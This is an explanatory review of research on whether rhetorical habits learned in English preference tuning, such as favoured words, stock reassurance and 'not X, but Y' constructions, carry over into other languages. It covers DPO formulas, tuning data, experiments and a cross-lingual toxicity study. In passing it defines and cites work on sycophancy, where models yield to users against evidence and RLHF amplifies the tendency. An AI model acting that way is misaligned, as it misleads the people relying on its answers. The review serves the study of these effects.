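# Do rhetorical habits learned in English preference tuning carry over into other languages?

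## Preference tuning, rhetorical habits and what carrying over means

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. Before release, developers train these models further to give the kind of answer people prefer, a step known as preference tuning. It affects both the content and the manner of an answer, including how warmly the model responds to a worried user, how sure it sounds, which words it favours, and when it agrees or declines to help. Much of this training uses English, but people also use the chatbots in German, Hindi, Swahili and many other languages, where some of the same mannerisms seem to appear. The question is whether they do carry over, and whether the English training is the reason.

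There are decent reasons to expect rhetorical habits learned in English preference tuning to carry over into other languages. A model uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for all its languages, so training on English examples could change its output in any of them. Abilities certainly carry over. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, sometimes followed instructions in other languages even though such instructions were very rare in its tuning data. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) found that further training in almost any language improved accuracy in all of them, although adding a second language to English beat English alone in about 74% of the configurations tested.

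But rhetorical habits are more tied to a particular language than accuracy is. The right answer to a sum is the same in every language, whereas "delve", a word that English-speaking chatbots notoriously overused, has no single German equivalent, and a sympathetic opening that sounds kind in English may sound intrusive in another language. A model could therefore learn these habits as features of English without changing how it writes German. If a habit does appear in German, English tuning is only one of several possible causes.

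### From base model to chatbot

Training starts with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B outputs George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, outputs only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

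The first of those stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, who wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked answers that models had produced for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers earned higher scores. The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

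Preference tuning means training a model on judgments of which of two answers is better. It can be done with reinforcement learning or, more simply, with direct preference optimization (DPO). As *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lays out the process, people still rank outputs and developers still combine the rankings, but DPO omits the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning and, usually, preference tuning. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The reward for these tasks depends on whether the answer is correct, so it affects tone less directly.

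Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style, and the way it works makes that plausible. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model towards one given answer word by word, whereas preference tuning works on whole answers and also pushes the model away from the rejected ones. In Lambert's example, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One answer bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other begins by acknowledging that the situation sounds stressful and calls the reaction normal. If raters keep choosing the second kind, the model becomes more likely to acknowledge stress, and it may do so more often even with users who are not stressed.

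### The two formulas

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, set it out along with DPO. Let x be the prompt, a the answer that the rater preferred and b the answer that the rater rejected. Let r(x, a) be the score of answer a to prompt x. The probability that a beats b is then

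P(a beats b | x) = exp r(x, a) / ( exp r(x, a) + exp r(x, b) )

The vertical bar means "given", and exp is the exponential function, which turns any score into a positive number. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 2 about 88%. A shorter form of the formula is σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model so that this formula gives high probability to the choices that raters made.

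DPO leaves out r and works on the language model directly. Its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is for one pair of answers

L = −log σ( β · log( π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ) − β · log( π(b | x) / π₀(b | x) ) )

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer a, and π₀(a | x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The reference model is a frozen copy from before preference tuning, usually taken just after supervised fine-tuning. Each fraction measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since preference tuning began. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how far the model may drift from the reference, and log is the natural logarithm. Training averages L over all the pairs.

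At the start of tuning, the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. If tuning then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.626 with β at 0.1. Further changes in the same direction would lower it more.

The formula has no term for why the rater preferred a. If the preferred answers open with sympathy more often than the rejected ones do, lowering the loss will tend to raise the probability of sympathetic openings, whether the raters liked the sympathy or only the better advice that followed it. The formula also has no term for language. The quantity β · log( π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ), which Yang and colleagues call the implicit reward, can be computed for an answer in Swahili just as it can for one in English, even if the tuning data contain no Swahili. The mathematics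 doesn't establish whether that value means anything in Swahili.

### Where English comes in

English most obviously enters preference tuning through the prompts and the people who judge the answers. InstructGPT's prompts were mostly in English, and its labelers worked mainly in English. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure aligned the model with a specific group of people, mostly their labelers and themselves. Public voting sites also lean toward English. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. By January 2024, the site had gathered around 240,000 votes, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Chinese accounted for 5%, and no other language reached 2%.

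Few developers publish the languages of their tuning data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an early and detailed account for Meta's models. General English made up 81.99% of the preference comparisons and the multilingual category 5.19%, with the rest covering code, reasoning and tool use. The multilingual share of the supervised fine-tuning data was 3.01%. Human annotators (linguists and native speakers) produced only 2.4% of that portion, or about 0.07% of all the supervised fine-tuning data.

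Those figures are now old, and some developers' data has since changed considerably. Apertus, a fully open model family from Swiss public institutions, is the clearest example. For the first version, *Apertus* (2025) reports that 34.22% of the supervised fine-tuning examples were in a multilingual category and another 22.54% were in a regional one, which included Romansh and Swiss German. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the two categories still made up about 41% in the second version.

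Only 2.41% of the 245,898 preference pairs that Xu and colleagues list for the same model come from a source in the multilingual category. The real share of other languages is probably somewhat higher, since the prompts also include ordinary user conversations whose languages the list doesn't state. Broad language coverage was a founding aim of the project, but its preference stage has a smaller labelled multilingual share than Llama 3's had two years earlier. The later stage that teaches the smaller Apertus model to follow the project's charter of values uses 8,354 prompts from an English safety dataset. So a developer can truthfully say that it tunes in many languages while the part of tuning that most affects the model's manner remains close to English-only.

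Other recent models vary widely in how much of their tuning was in English. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a small model whose supervised fine-tuning used only English and Russian, with Russian making up about 18% of the examples, though its developers also tested it in eight other languages. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes a model whose later training was all in English. It kept the translation quality of its starting point across 36 languages and lost a little on knowledge and reasoning questions in 12. It is less useful for studying carry-over than its English-only training suggests, because its starting point appears to be an already instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 E4B, and any mannerism in its German could come from Google's tuning. All of these figures describe models with public weights and may not hold for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

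English can also influence preference tuning through the judge that scores the answers. Humans no longer make most of the comparisons in a pipeline like that of Apertus 1.5. For the offline part of preference tuning, which only the larger model received, Xu and colleagues had 24 language models answer each prompt, then used another language model call to score each answer from 1 to 5. The scoring instructions are in English whatever the language of the answer, and they set higher scores for some ways of answering than for others. Under the heading of honesty, a correct and confident answer earns a 5, while a correct but uncertain one earns a 4. The same ranking applies to answers in Italian, with no input from Italian speakers.

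Yang and colleagues took a version of Llama 3 that had been preference-tuned on English data, used its implicit reward to label pairs of answers in Spanish, Russian, German and French, and then tuned the model on those pairs. They compared the labels with GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 pairs per language. When the prompt was in the same language as the answer, the two agreed on 54 to 57% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the prompt was in English, with an instruction to answer in the other language, agreement rose to between 61 and 69%, compared with 71% for English answers. With only 100 pairs, 56% in a single language could easily be luck, and GPT-4o may share some preferences with the model it was checking. Still, preferences learned in English seem to carry over to other languages to some extent, more so when part of the input stays in English. *CroCo* (2026) likewise tunes multilingual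 models towards a reward model's scores, without human annotation in each language.

Translation is the remaining route. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on a large model from NVIDIA, describes multilingual tuning data made up of parallel sentences and machine translations of English examples in mathematics, code and science. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's team had mostly avoided translated tuning data, partly because of the risk of translationese (traces of the source language or of translation itself in the text). The team made an exception for mathematical reasoning because its language is simple.

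Preference judgments from native speakers exist but are scarce. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses two collections of them, HelpSteer3 and CARE, which together supplied 4,885 training samples in 14 languages. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site that collects prompts and votes, mostly in French so far, and plans to collect tens of thousands of each in other languages. *CAPO* (2025) found that four earlier studies had created multilingual preference datasets but released none of them. It instead used machine translations that humans had corrected, with the corrected version as the preferred answer, and trained on 800 pairs.

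### What counts as a rhetorical habit

A rhetorical habit is a recurring way of wording or framing answers that the content and the situation do not call for. This definition follows Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research and public complaints about eight developers' models. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* defines a verbal tic as "a recurrent expression or discourse pattern only weakly tied to local communicative need". Its categories range from single words to long-windedness and include stock openings, formulaic contrasts, routine praise and generic reassurance.

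Meta's team noticed some of these patterns while preparing the tuning data for Llama 3: too many emojis and exclamation points, and an overly apologetic tone. It rebalanced the examples containing "I'm sorry" or "I apologize". Such habits can be hard to correct because they are sometimes appropriate, as when a user should get an apology.

Counting is therefore only a start. Technical terms recur because they are necessary to the subject, and a reassuring sentence that is ordinary decency after a bereavement is a tic after a question about spreadsheet formulas. So Wu and colleagues propose two measures: incidence, the share of answers in which the pattern occurs at all, and unwarranted incidence, the share in which annotators judge at least one occurrence unnecessary or out of place.

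A habit's overall incidence can differ between languages even when its unwarranted incidence is the same. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 English and 1,000 German conversations with a chatbot, and more of the English users write about personal troubles. Reassuring phrases occur in 300 of the English answers and 150 of the German ones, so the habit looks half as strong in German. But annotators find the reassurance out of place in 80 answers in each language. Unwarranted incidence is therefore 8% in both, and the difference in overall incidence comes entirely from what people asked about.

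Comparing languages adds further problems. According to Wu and colleagues, English lists of marker words transfer poorly to Chinese, where counts depend on how the text is divided into words and norms vary by register. A list translated from English would also miss habits that have their own wording in the new language, such as the stock Chinese reassurance that translates roughly as "catch you steadily". The same grammatical form can draw a real distinction in one passage and add empty emphasis in the next. Longer answers also leave more room for any pattern to occur, so a model that writes longer answers in English will seem to have more habits there.

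Some complaints concern what a model endorses or decides rather than how it words its answer. Sycophancy means agreeing with or yielding to the user against the evidence or the model's own earlier answer. Detecting it requires checking what the model endorsed. Counting flattering phrases is not enough, because a model can yield without using a stock phrase or repeat one while firmly correcting the user's mistake. Refusals need similar care, since the wording of a refusal and the decision to refuse could carry over separately.

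### Carry-over as a matter of cause

Carry-over is a change in a rhetorical habit in one language caused by preference tuning in another. Similar habits in English and German answers are only weak evidence of carry-over, because a shared source other than the English tuning could have produced them in both languages.

A clean test would fine-tune one base model on supervised examples, then make two copies of it. Researchers would tune the first copy on English preference pairs in which the preferred answer tends to show the habit, such as unneeded reassurance. They would tune the second on English pairs with the same prompts, the same number of answers and similar lengths, but with reassurance equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Both copies would then answer the same questions in English and in other languages, and annotators who know each language would count the cases of unneeded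 reassurance. Any difference beyond chance would have to come from what the English pairs rewarded.

The balanced copy is a better control than the base model, because preference tuning changes many things at once, including length and layout, and a base model hardly behaves as an assistant. It is also better than a control set that punishes reassurance, because that comparison would mix the effect of encouraging the habit with the effect of suppressing it.

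The carry-over ratio puts a number on the result. It is the change in the other language divided by the change in English, with each change measured against the control copy:

carry-over ratio = (habit-favouring copy − balanced copy, in the other language) / (habit-favouring copy − balanced copy, in English)

The figures below are invented. They show the share of answers with unwarranted reassurance.

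| Language | Habit-favouring copy | Balanced copy | Change | Carry-over ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 2% | 10 points | – |
| German | 7% | 2% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| Swahili | 3% | 2% | 1 point | 0.1 |

The ratio of the change in another language to the change in English is 0.5 for German and 0.1 for Swahili. A ratio of 0 would mean that nothing carried over, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the habit grew as much in the other language as in English. The ratio can also be above 1 or below 0.

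The ratio is meaningless if English tuning barely changes the habit in English, because the denominator is then close to zero. Small effects also take many answers to detect. With 1,000 answers from each copy, the one-point difference in Swahili could easily be due to chance, and it would take roughly 5,000 from each to be fairly sure of it. The count must also be equally sensitive in every language. If annotators or software caught only half of the Swahili cases, the measured ratio would be half the true one, and the experimenters would mistake poor detection for weak carry-over.

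A low ratio is harder to interpret in a low-resource language such as Swahili, which has little text available for training, than in a high-resource language such as German. It might mean that the habit is tied to English, or that the model writes Swahili too poorly to show much of a style.

### Four things that look like carry-over

Outside such an experiment, a German answer with an English-sounding habit has at least four other possible histories.

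- Translationese can give German answers an English cast if developers fine-tuned the model on translated examples, as happened with part of the data for Nemotron 3 Ultra, even when preference tuning had no effect on German whatever.
- Training data written by other models can pass on those models' habits directly, and this is a live possibility for Apertus 1.5, whose developers had three other language models rewrite the answers in a set of 286,000 non-English conversations.
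- Local raters with the same taste may reward the habit for themselves, so that French votes for reassuring French answers would produce reassuring French without any help from English.
- The habit may already be in the base model, because people write that way in the language in question or because the web text it learned from includes the output of earlier chatbots.

The two-copy test rules out all four alternatives at once, because both copies share the same base model and fine-tuning data, and neither is trained on preference judgments in German. A survey of released chatbots lacks these controls, so researchers have to rule out the alternatives one at a time, usually without access to the training data.

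In the second case, the models that write the German training examples may themselves have learned their rhetorical habits from English preference tuning. English would then have an indirect influence, through an earlier model. Strictly speaking, the new model is still imitating German text, so a developer could fix the habits by replacing the German examples and leaving the English preference data alone.

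### The argument in steps

The case for saying that English tuning gives chatbots their habits in other languages rests on five premises.

1. English preference tuning creates the habit in English, or strengthens it beyond what the base model and supervised fine-tuning already supply.
2. The preference data behind current chatbots are largely English, or reflect judgments from English-language raters, instructions and reward models.
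3. The changes that tuning makes inside a model are at least partly common to its languages.
4. When researchers tune a model on English pairs alone, the habit changes in other languages too.
5. Released chatbots show the habit in other languages to a degree that the four look-alikes cannot account for.

If all five hold for a habit, English preference tuning is a cause of that habit in other languages, though perhaps only one of several.

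The published language shares support the second premise for the open models that disclose them, most strongly for Apertus 1.5, but leave it uncertain for the commercial chatbots most people use. The third premise, which is about mechanism, would be unnecessary if there were enough experiments on the fourth. But experiments will never cover every model and language, and a known mechanism would give some reason to extend their results to the rest. The fourth premise establishes that carry-over can happen, but the fifth is needed to establish that it has happened in a product people use. That is much harder to show because the look-alikes tend to be present together.

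The premises also have to hold for the same habit. Speakers can refuse a request in any language, so it would not be very surprising if a model that learned to refuse in English also refused in German. The fourth premise is harder even to state for a favoured word, because someone must first decide which German word would count as the same habit.

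## Whether preference tuning creates the habits in English

Most of the direct evidence on the first premise, that preference tuning creates or strengthens the habits in English, concerns vocabulary. Favoured words are easy to count within English, though they may be hard to match between languages. Anyone testing the premise has to separate the effect of raters' judgments from the effects of earlier training.

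### The puzzle of "delve"

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found 21 words whose use jumped for no obvious reason in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024, and which ChatGPT-3.5 also used more than human authors did. "Delves", the most extreme, rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words. The words were far more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in Wikipedia, news text or research preprints, so the model was probably not just repeating its original training data. They were also not especially frequent in any national variety of English, which counts against a popular theory that "delve" came from Nigerian raters.

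Juzek and Ward then used the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 to measure how unpredictable human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites were. With the base version, the two were about equally unpredictable (1.616 for the human text and 1.633 for ChatGPT's). With the tuned version, ChatGPT's text was clearly easier to predict (0.886, against 1.051 for the human text). This suggests that something in the tuning makes ChatGPT's text more predictable, though not necessarily because of the 21 words.

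Juzek and Ward's experiment with 201 people in India did not support the idea that raters like words such as "delve". Participants slightly preferred abstracts without these words, but the difference could easily be due to chance. When an abstract's first sentence contained "delve", participants chose the other version about 58% of the time. But Juzek and Ward had told ChatGPT to include the words, which may have made those abstracts worse, and they called the experiment inconclusive.

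Some later work treats the matter as more settled. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) says Juzek and Ward concluded that preference tuning is the most likely origin of these words. It then reasons that if the tuning data are mostly English, other languages should show translations of the favoured English words or formal near-equivalents. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the explanation from single words to the "Not X. Y" construction, but describes the attribution to preference tuning as inferential.

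### Llama before and after tuning

Juzek and Ward (2025) made a second attempt in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, using Llama 3.2-3B, a small Meta model with Base and Instruct versions. They sampled 10,000 biomedical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were widely used, and dropped the very short ones. They split each of the remaining 9,853 in half and had both versions continue from the first half. After GPT-4o removed chatty comments, they had 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct.

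| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The exact percentage increases (8,342% for "nuanced") are not very meaningful, because 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in everything Base wrote. Instruct clearly used the word more, since it produced it more than a hundred times. "Radar" is on the list because a few abstracts were about radar and Instruct stuck to the topic better.

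Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors did in the real second halves. The list included 28 of the 32 words that earlier research had named as typical of chatbots. So whatever separates Instruct from Base accounts for much of the vocabulary that people complain about.

Preference tuning is only part of what separates Llama's Base and Instruct models. Instruct also went through supervised fine-tuning, training in tool use and safety work. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to cause word overuse, but that doesn't rule them out, and Meta's accounts make the stages hard to tell apart. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the later training was repeated in six rounds, and that much of the fine-tuning data came from earlier versions of Llama. For some of that data, a model wrote several answers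 to a prompt and a reward model picked the one to imitate. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar practice in the previous generation, whose smaller chat models learned from the largest model's best-scored answers. Raters' tastes can therefore also enter during supervised fine-tuning. Comparing Base with Instruct shows that the overuse began after the base model was finished, but not at which step.

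### What the raters chose

The second half of the study tested whether raters like these words. GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set, this time without anyone forcing the words in. Juzek and Ward kept the abstracts between 90 and 110 words long and removed any that contained the best-known examples, such as "delve" and "realm", leaving 8,710. They scored each abstract by adding up its words' percentage increases in frequency from Base to Instruct and dividing the total by 1,000, so one "underscore" added about 2.8 and one "of" almost nothing. They then paired high-scoring and low-scoring versions of the same abstract and chose 30 pairs with wide gaps in score and similar lengths. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and the others 1.7.

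The 400 participants came from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used, because technology companies often recruit raters there. 90% were from Africa. Each participant saw 20 of the pairs. After exclusions, 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings remained, and raters chose the word-heavy version in 52.4% of them. A chi-square test found that if raters had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

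That test wrongly treats the ratings as independent, since the same people rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for this and reported a very large test statistic of 33.2, but it compares 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. It implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, short of the usual threshold of about two.

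The word-heavy version won only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, against 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" seemed to in the first study. That may be right, but they noticed the pattern after the fact, and the ratings still don't support their most dramatic example.

Juzek and Ward excluded 187 participants, or 46.8%: 158 for failing attention checks, 18 for answering too fast and 11 for completing too little. Similar rates occur in other online studies. One of their explanations is that hurried raters take certain words as a sign of quality, but the filters removed many of the hurried raters. This could have biased the result in either direction, because paid raters under time pressure might show a stronger preference than 52.4% or might choose at random.

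### How a small preference could grow

Even a preference this slight could make a word dozens of times more common. Preference tuning moves the model towards whichever answers score higher instead of reproducing the raters' 52-to-48 split, so a small lead in score can add up.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 52.4% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of log(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.096. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out what happens if tuning runs all the way to its theoretical optimum. In the notation used earlier for DPO (their β is the inverse of this one), the result is

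π(a | x) = π₀(a | x) · exp( r(x, a) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that all answers are either word-heavy or plain, and that the two kinds differ in score only by that 0.096. Tuning then multiplies the odds of a word-heavy answer by exp(0.096 / β). With β at 0.1 the factor is about 2.6. With β at 0.01, which permits more drift, it is about 15,000. Developers can also tune in several rounds, using the result of each as the reference for the next, and then the factors multiply.

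| Word-heavy share before tuning | After one round, β = 0.1 | After three rounds, β = 0.1 | After one round, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 15% | 99% |
| 10% | 23% | 66% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 72% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Both values of β occur in practice, but real training stops well short of the optimum, especially when β is small, so the last column shows a limit rather than a forecast. The formula also implies that this kind of tuning reweights answers the model could already produce, so strictly it amplifies a habit that was already possible, however rare, rather than creating one. Shapira and colleagues show that the change is small when nearly all of the model's answers, or nearly none, have the feature in question.

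Experimental evidence indicates that reward models can pick up a rare signal. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every example containing a list from a set of preference data and trained a reward model on the rest. Given pairs of answers that were identical except for a list, the model scored the list version higher 51% of the time. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one did not. The figure rose to 77.5% when these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, and to 71.5% when they made up only 0.14%. The researchers also tuned a language model with reward models biased towards bold text and lists, and its answers contained more of both. The increase was larger when the model kept generating new answers for scoring during training than when it learned from one fixed batch.

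In that experiment, however, the added pairs always favoured the list, whereas Juzek and Ward's raters were almost evenly split. Juzek and Ward did not tune a model on their ratings, so the claim that a 52.4% preference can make a chatbot overuse "underscores" still rests on a calculation.

### Phrases that models may copy from one another

The phrase "testament to" suggests a different explanation. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) had 13 models continue 500 British English texts from the first 500 words of each, and did the same with Czech. "Testament to" occurred 222 times per million words in the models' English and 7 times per million in the human texts. "A testament to the" occurred 163 times per million in the models' output and never in the human texts. That string was rare or absent in the base models but common in instruction-tuned models from several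 companies.

The comparison was not perfectly even, because only the tuned models were told to write at least five thousand words. Still, it agrees with the Llama result that models pick up the phrase after base training. Milička and colleagues propose that it spreads because developers fine-tune their models on text written by other models. If so, a model could overuse "testament to" even if its company's raters had no special liking for the phrase.

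The data for this route exist. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the fine-tuning examples for the standard chat version of OLMo 3, an open model, come partly from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Those for the reasoning version come from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

Models sound different in many respects, which one might not expect if they mostly copied one another. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared answers from 18 models to the same English prompts. On their scale, 1 means two models' answers are as similar as two answers from the same model, and 0 means they are no more alike than random answers. Overall meaning scored 0.905, but one measure of shared word sequences scored 0.341, and stock openings scored only 0.115. Because these scores are averages,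 a few phrases could still have spread widely while most wording stayed distinct.

Copying can explain how "testament to" reached a second company's model, but some model must have overused it first, possibly because raters liked it.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

Outside researchers can rarely see which reward produced a habit, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) identifies the reward behind one. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in playful metaphors. With GPT-5.4, staff noticed that these words were concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", an optional personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

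The Nerdy personality's prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of this. The rest came from a reward that OpenAI used in reinforcement learning to encourage that style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to be higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions increased under that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same relative proportion without it.

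In relative terms, a habit can grow equally everywhere and still be much rarer outside the setting where it was rewarded. Suppose mentions doubled both with the prompt, from 78 to 156, and without it, from 1 to 2. These figures are invented but in line with the gap between Nerdy and other responses. A ratio of the absolute changes, like the carry-over ratio, would be only about 0.01.

Mentions of goblins also spread to later models through fine-tuning data. Rewarded answers mentioned the creatures, the model then mentioned them more often, and some of its output became examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. That model launched without the personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins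 in its fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. As a stopgap, it told the model in its coding tool Codex to avoid them unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

OpenAI's Nerdy reward is the clearest case of a reward spreading a habit beyond its intended context, and of a later model then picking up that habit by imitation. This fits Milička and colleagues' explanation, except that the copying happened within one company. It is less certain that the habit came from preference tuning, because OpenAI does not say whether the reward was based on human comparisons.

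It is also not evidence about other languages, because OpenAI gives no breakdown by language. A model can use the same English word with or without a personality prompt, but for the habit to appear in German, the model would have to produce "Kobold" or some other creature in sentences where a German writer might never mention one.

### Comparing the stages of open models

Researchers can separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning by testing a copy of the model after each stage. Several open projects now publish such copies. Qiu and colleagues compared two of these projects, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, in English and found that many of the stylistic differences between the two models became pronounced at supervised fine-tuning. By the end of training, the models had become less alike in how they opened and closed answers and in their use of headings, but more alike in how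 densely they used lists. These differences show when each model's conventions took shape, but are less informative about whether a particular convention became more frequent.

The most detailed stage-by-stage evidence on a single habit comes from Mandarin. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied *bushi X, ershi Y*, the Chinese counterpart of "not X, but Y". In all five open model families they tested, the construction was more frequent after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model. Two of the families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, also have public post-DPO versions, in which it was more frequent still. In both projects' preference data, the construction appeared in a larger share of preferred answers than of rejected ones, by 14.7% for Tülu 3 and 26.5% for OLMo 2.

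Three of five reward models also gave higher scores to "not X, but Y" than to "Y, not X" in 73 to 78% of the comparisons that were not ties, even when a separate model had rated the two versions equal in quality. One of the other two favoured the reversed order. These results roughly fit the premise, since the bias appears in the data, in some reward models and in the tuned models' output. But Peng and colleagues point out that the evidence is observational and that only controlled retraining could establish the cause. Another difficulty is that most of the open models don't overuse the construction, even though their use of it increases at each stage. Ten of the twelve used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, whereas the human texts averaged 0.94 and the five commercial models between 2.4 and 8.7.

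Which stage matters more seems to depend on the habit and the model. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that agreement with users' stated views rose over the later stages in all four open projects tested, most sharply at DPO in OLMo 3.1 32B. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that the range of OLMo 2's stories narrowed most during supervised fine-tuning in the 7-billion-parameter version and during DPO in the 13-billion-parameter version.

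Tuning can also remove a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and none in the tuned version. By the same measure, GPT-4.1 produced 10.62 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 9.09. The paper attributes the difference to each company's reinforcement learning from human feedback, but its comparison of base and tuned models has the same weakness as Juzek and Ward's.

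The premise that tuning creates these habits in English is well supported if "tuning" means everything that happens after the base model, but only moderately supported for preference tuning alone. The evidence best supports the view that preference tuning amplifies habits that supervised fine-tuning has often already introduced. The key comparison is missing for favoured words, which started the debate, because none of these studies tracked "nuanced" or "underscore" through the separate stages of an English pipeline. Juzek and Ward name OLMo as a good candidate for further tests. If most of the increase in these words occurred during supervised fine-tuning, English preference data could account for only the rest, and the search for the source of similar words in German would have to begin with the German fine-tuning examples.

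## Experiments that tune in English and test in other languages

Researchers can test the fourth premise directly by tuning a model on English alone and checking whether its output changes in other languages. Several teams have done this, mostly to make models safer or more useful. They found that the effects of English tuning carry over to other languages, but few measured rhetorical habits.

### Less toxic text in 17 languages

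The cleanest of these experiments is in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024). It applied DPO to six models using 24,576 English pairs. In each pair, the preferred answer was a harmless continuation of a prompt and the rejected one was toxic, containing text such as threats, insults or obscenity.

They then tested the models in 17 languages with prompts meant to provoke toxic text. Some prompts were professionally translated from English, and others were written with a particular culture in mind. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, each 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored them for toxicity. The table shows the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

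| Model | Weights trained | Before DPO | After DPO | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | all | 46.8% | 3.9% | 92% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | all | 45.6% | 6.3% | 86% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | adapter | 49.2% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Llama 2 7B | adapter | 55.5% | 21.4% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | adapter | 64.2% | 20.1% | 69% |
| Aya-23 8B | adapter | 56.8% | 23.2% | 59% |

These percentages look high because a prompt counts if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If all prompts were equally provocative and the continuations independent, mGPT's 46.8% and 3.9% would correspond to about 2.5% and 0.16% of single continuations being toxic. Even if English is one of the 17 languages, it can't account for the result, because one language can move the average by at most 6 points and mGPT's fell by 43.

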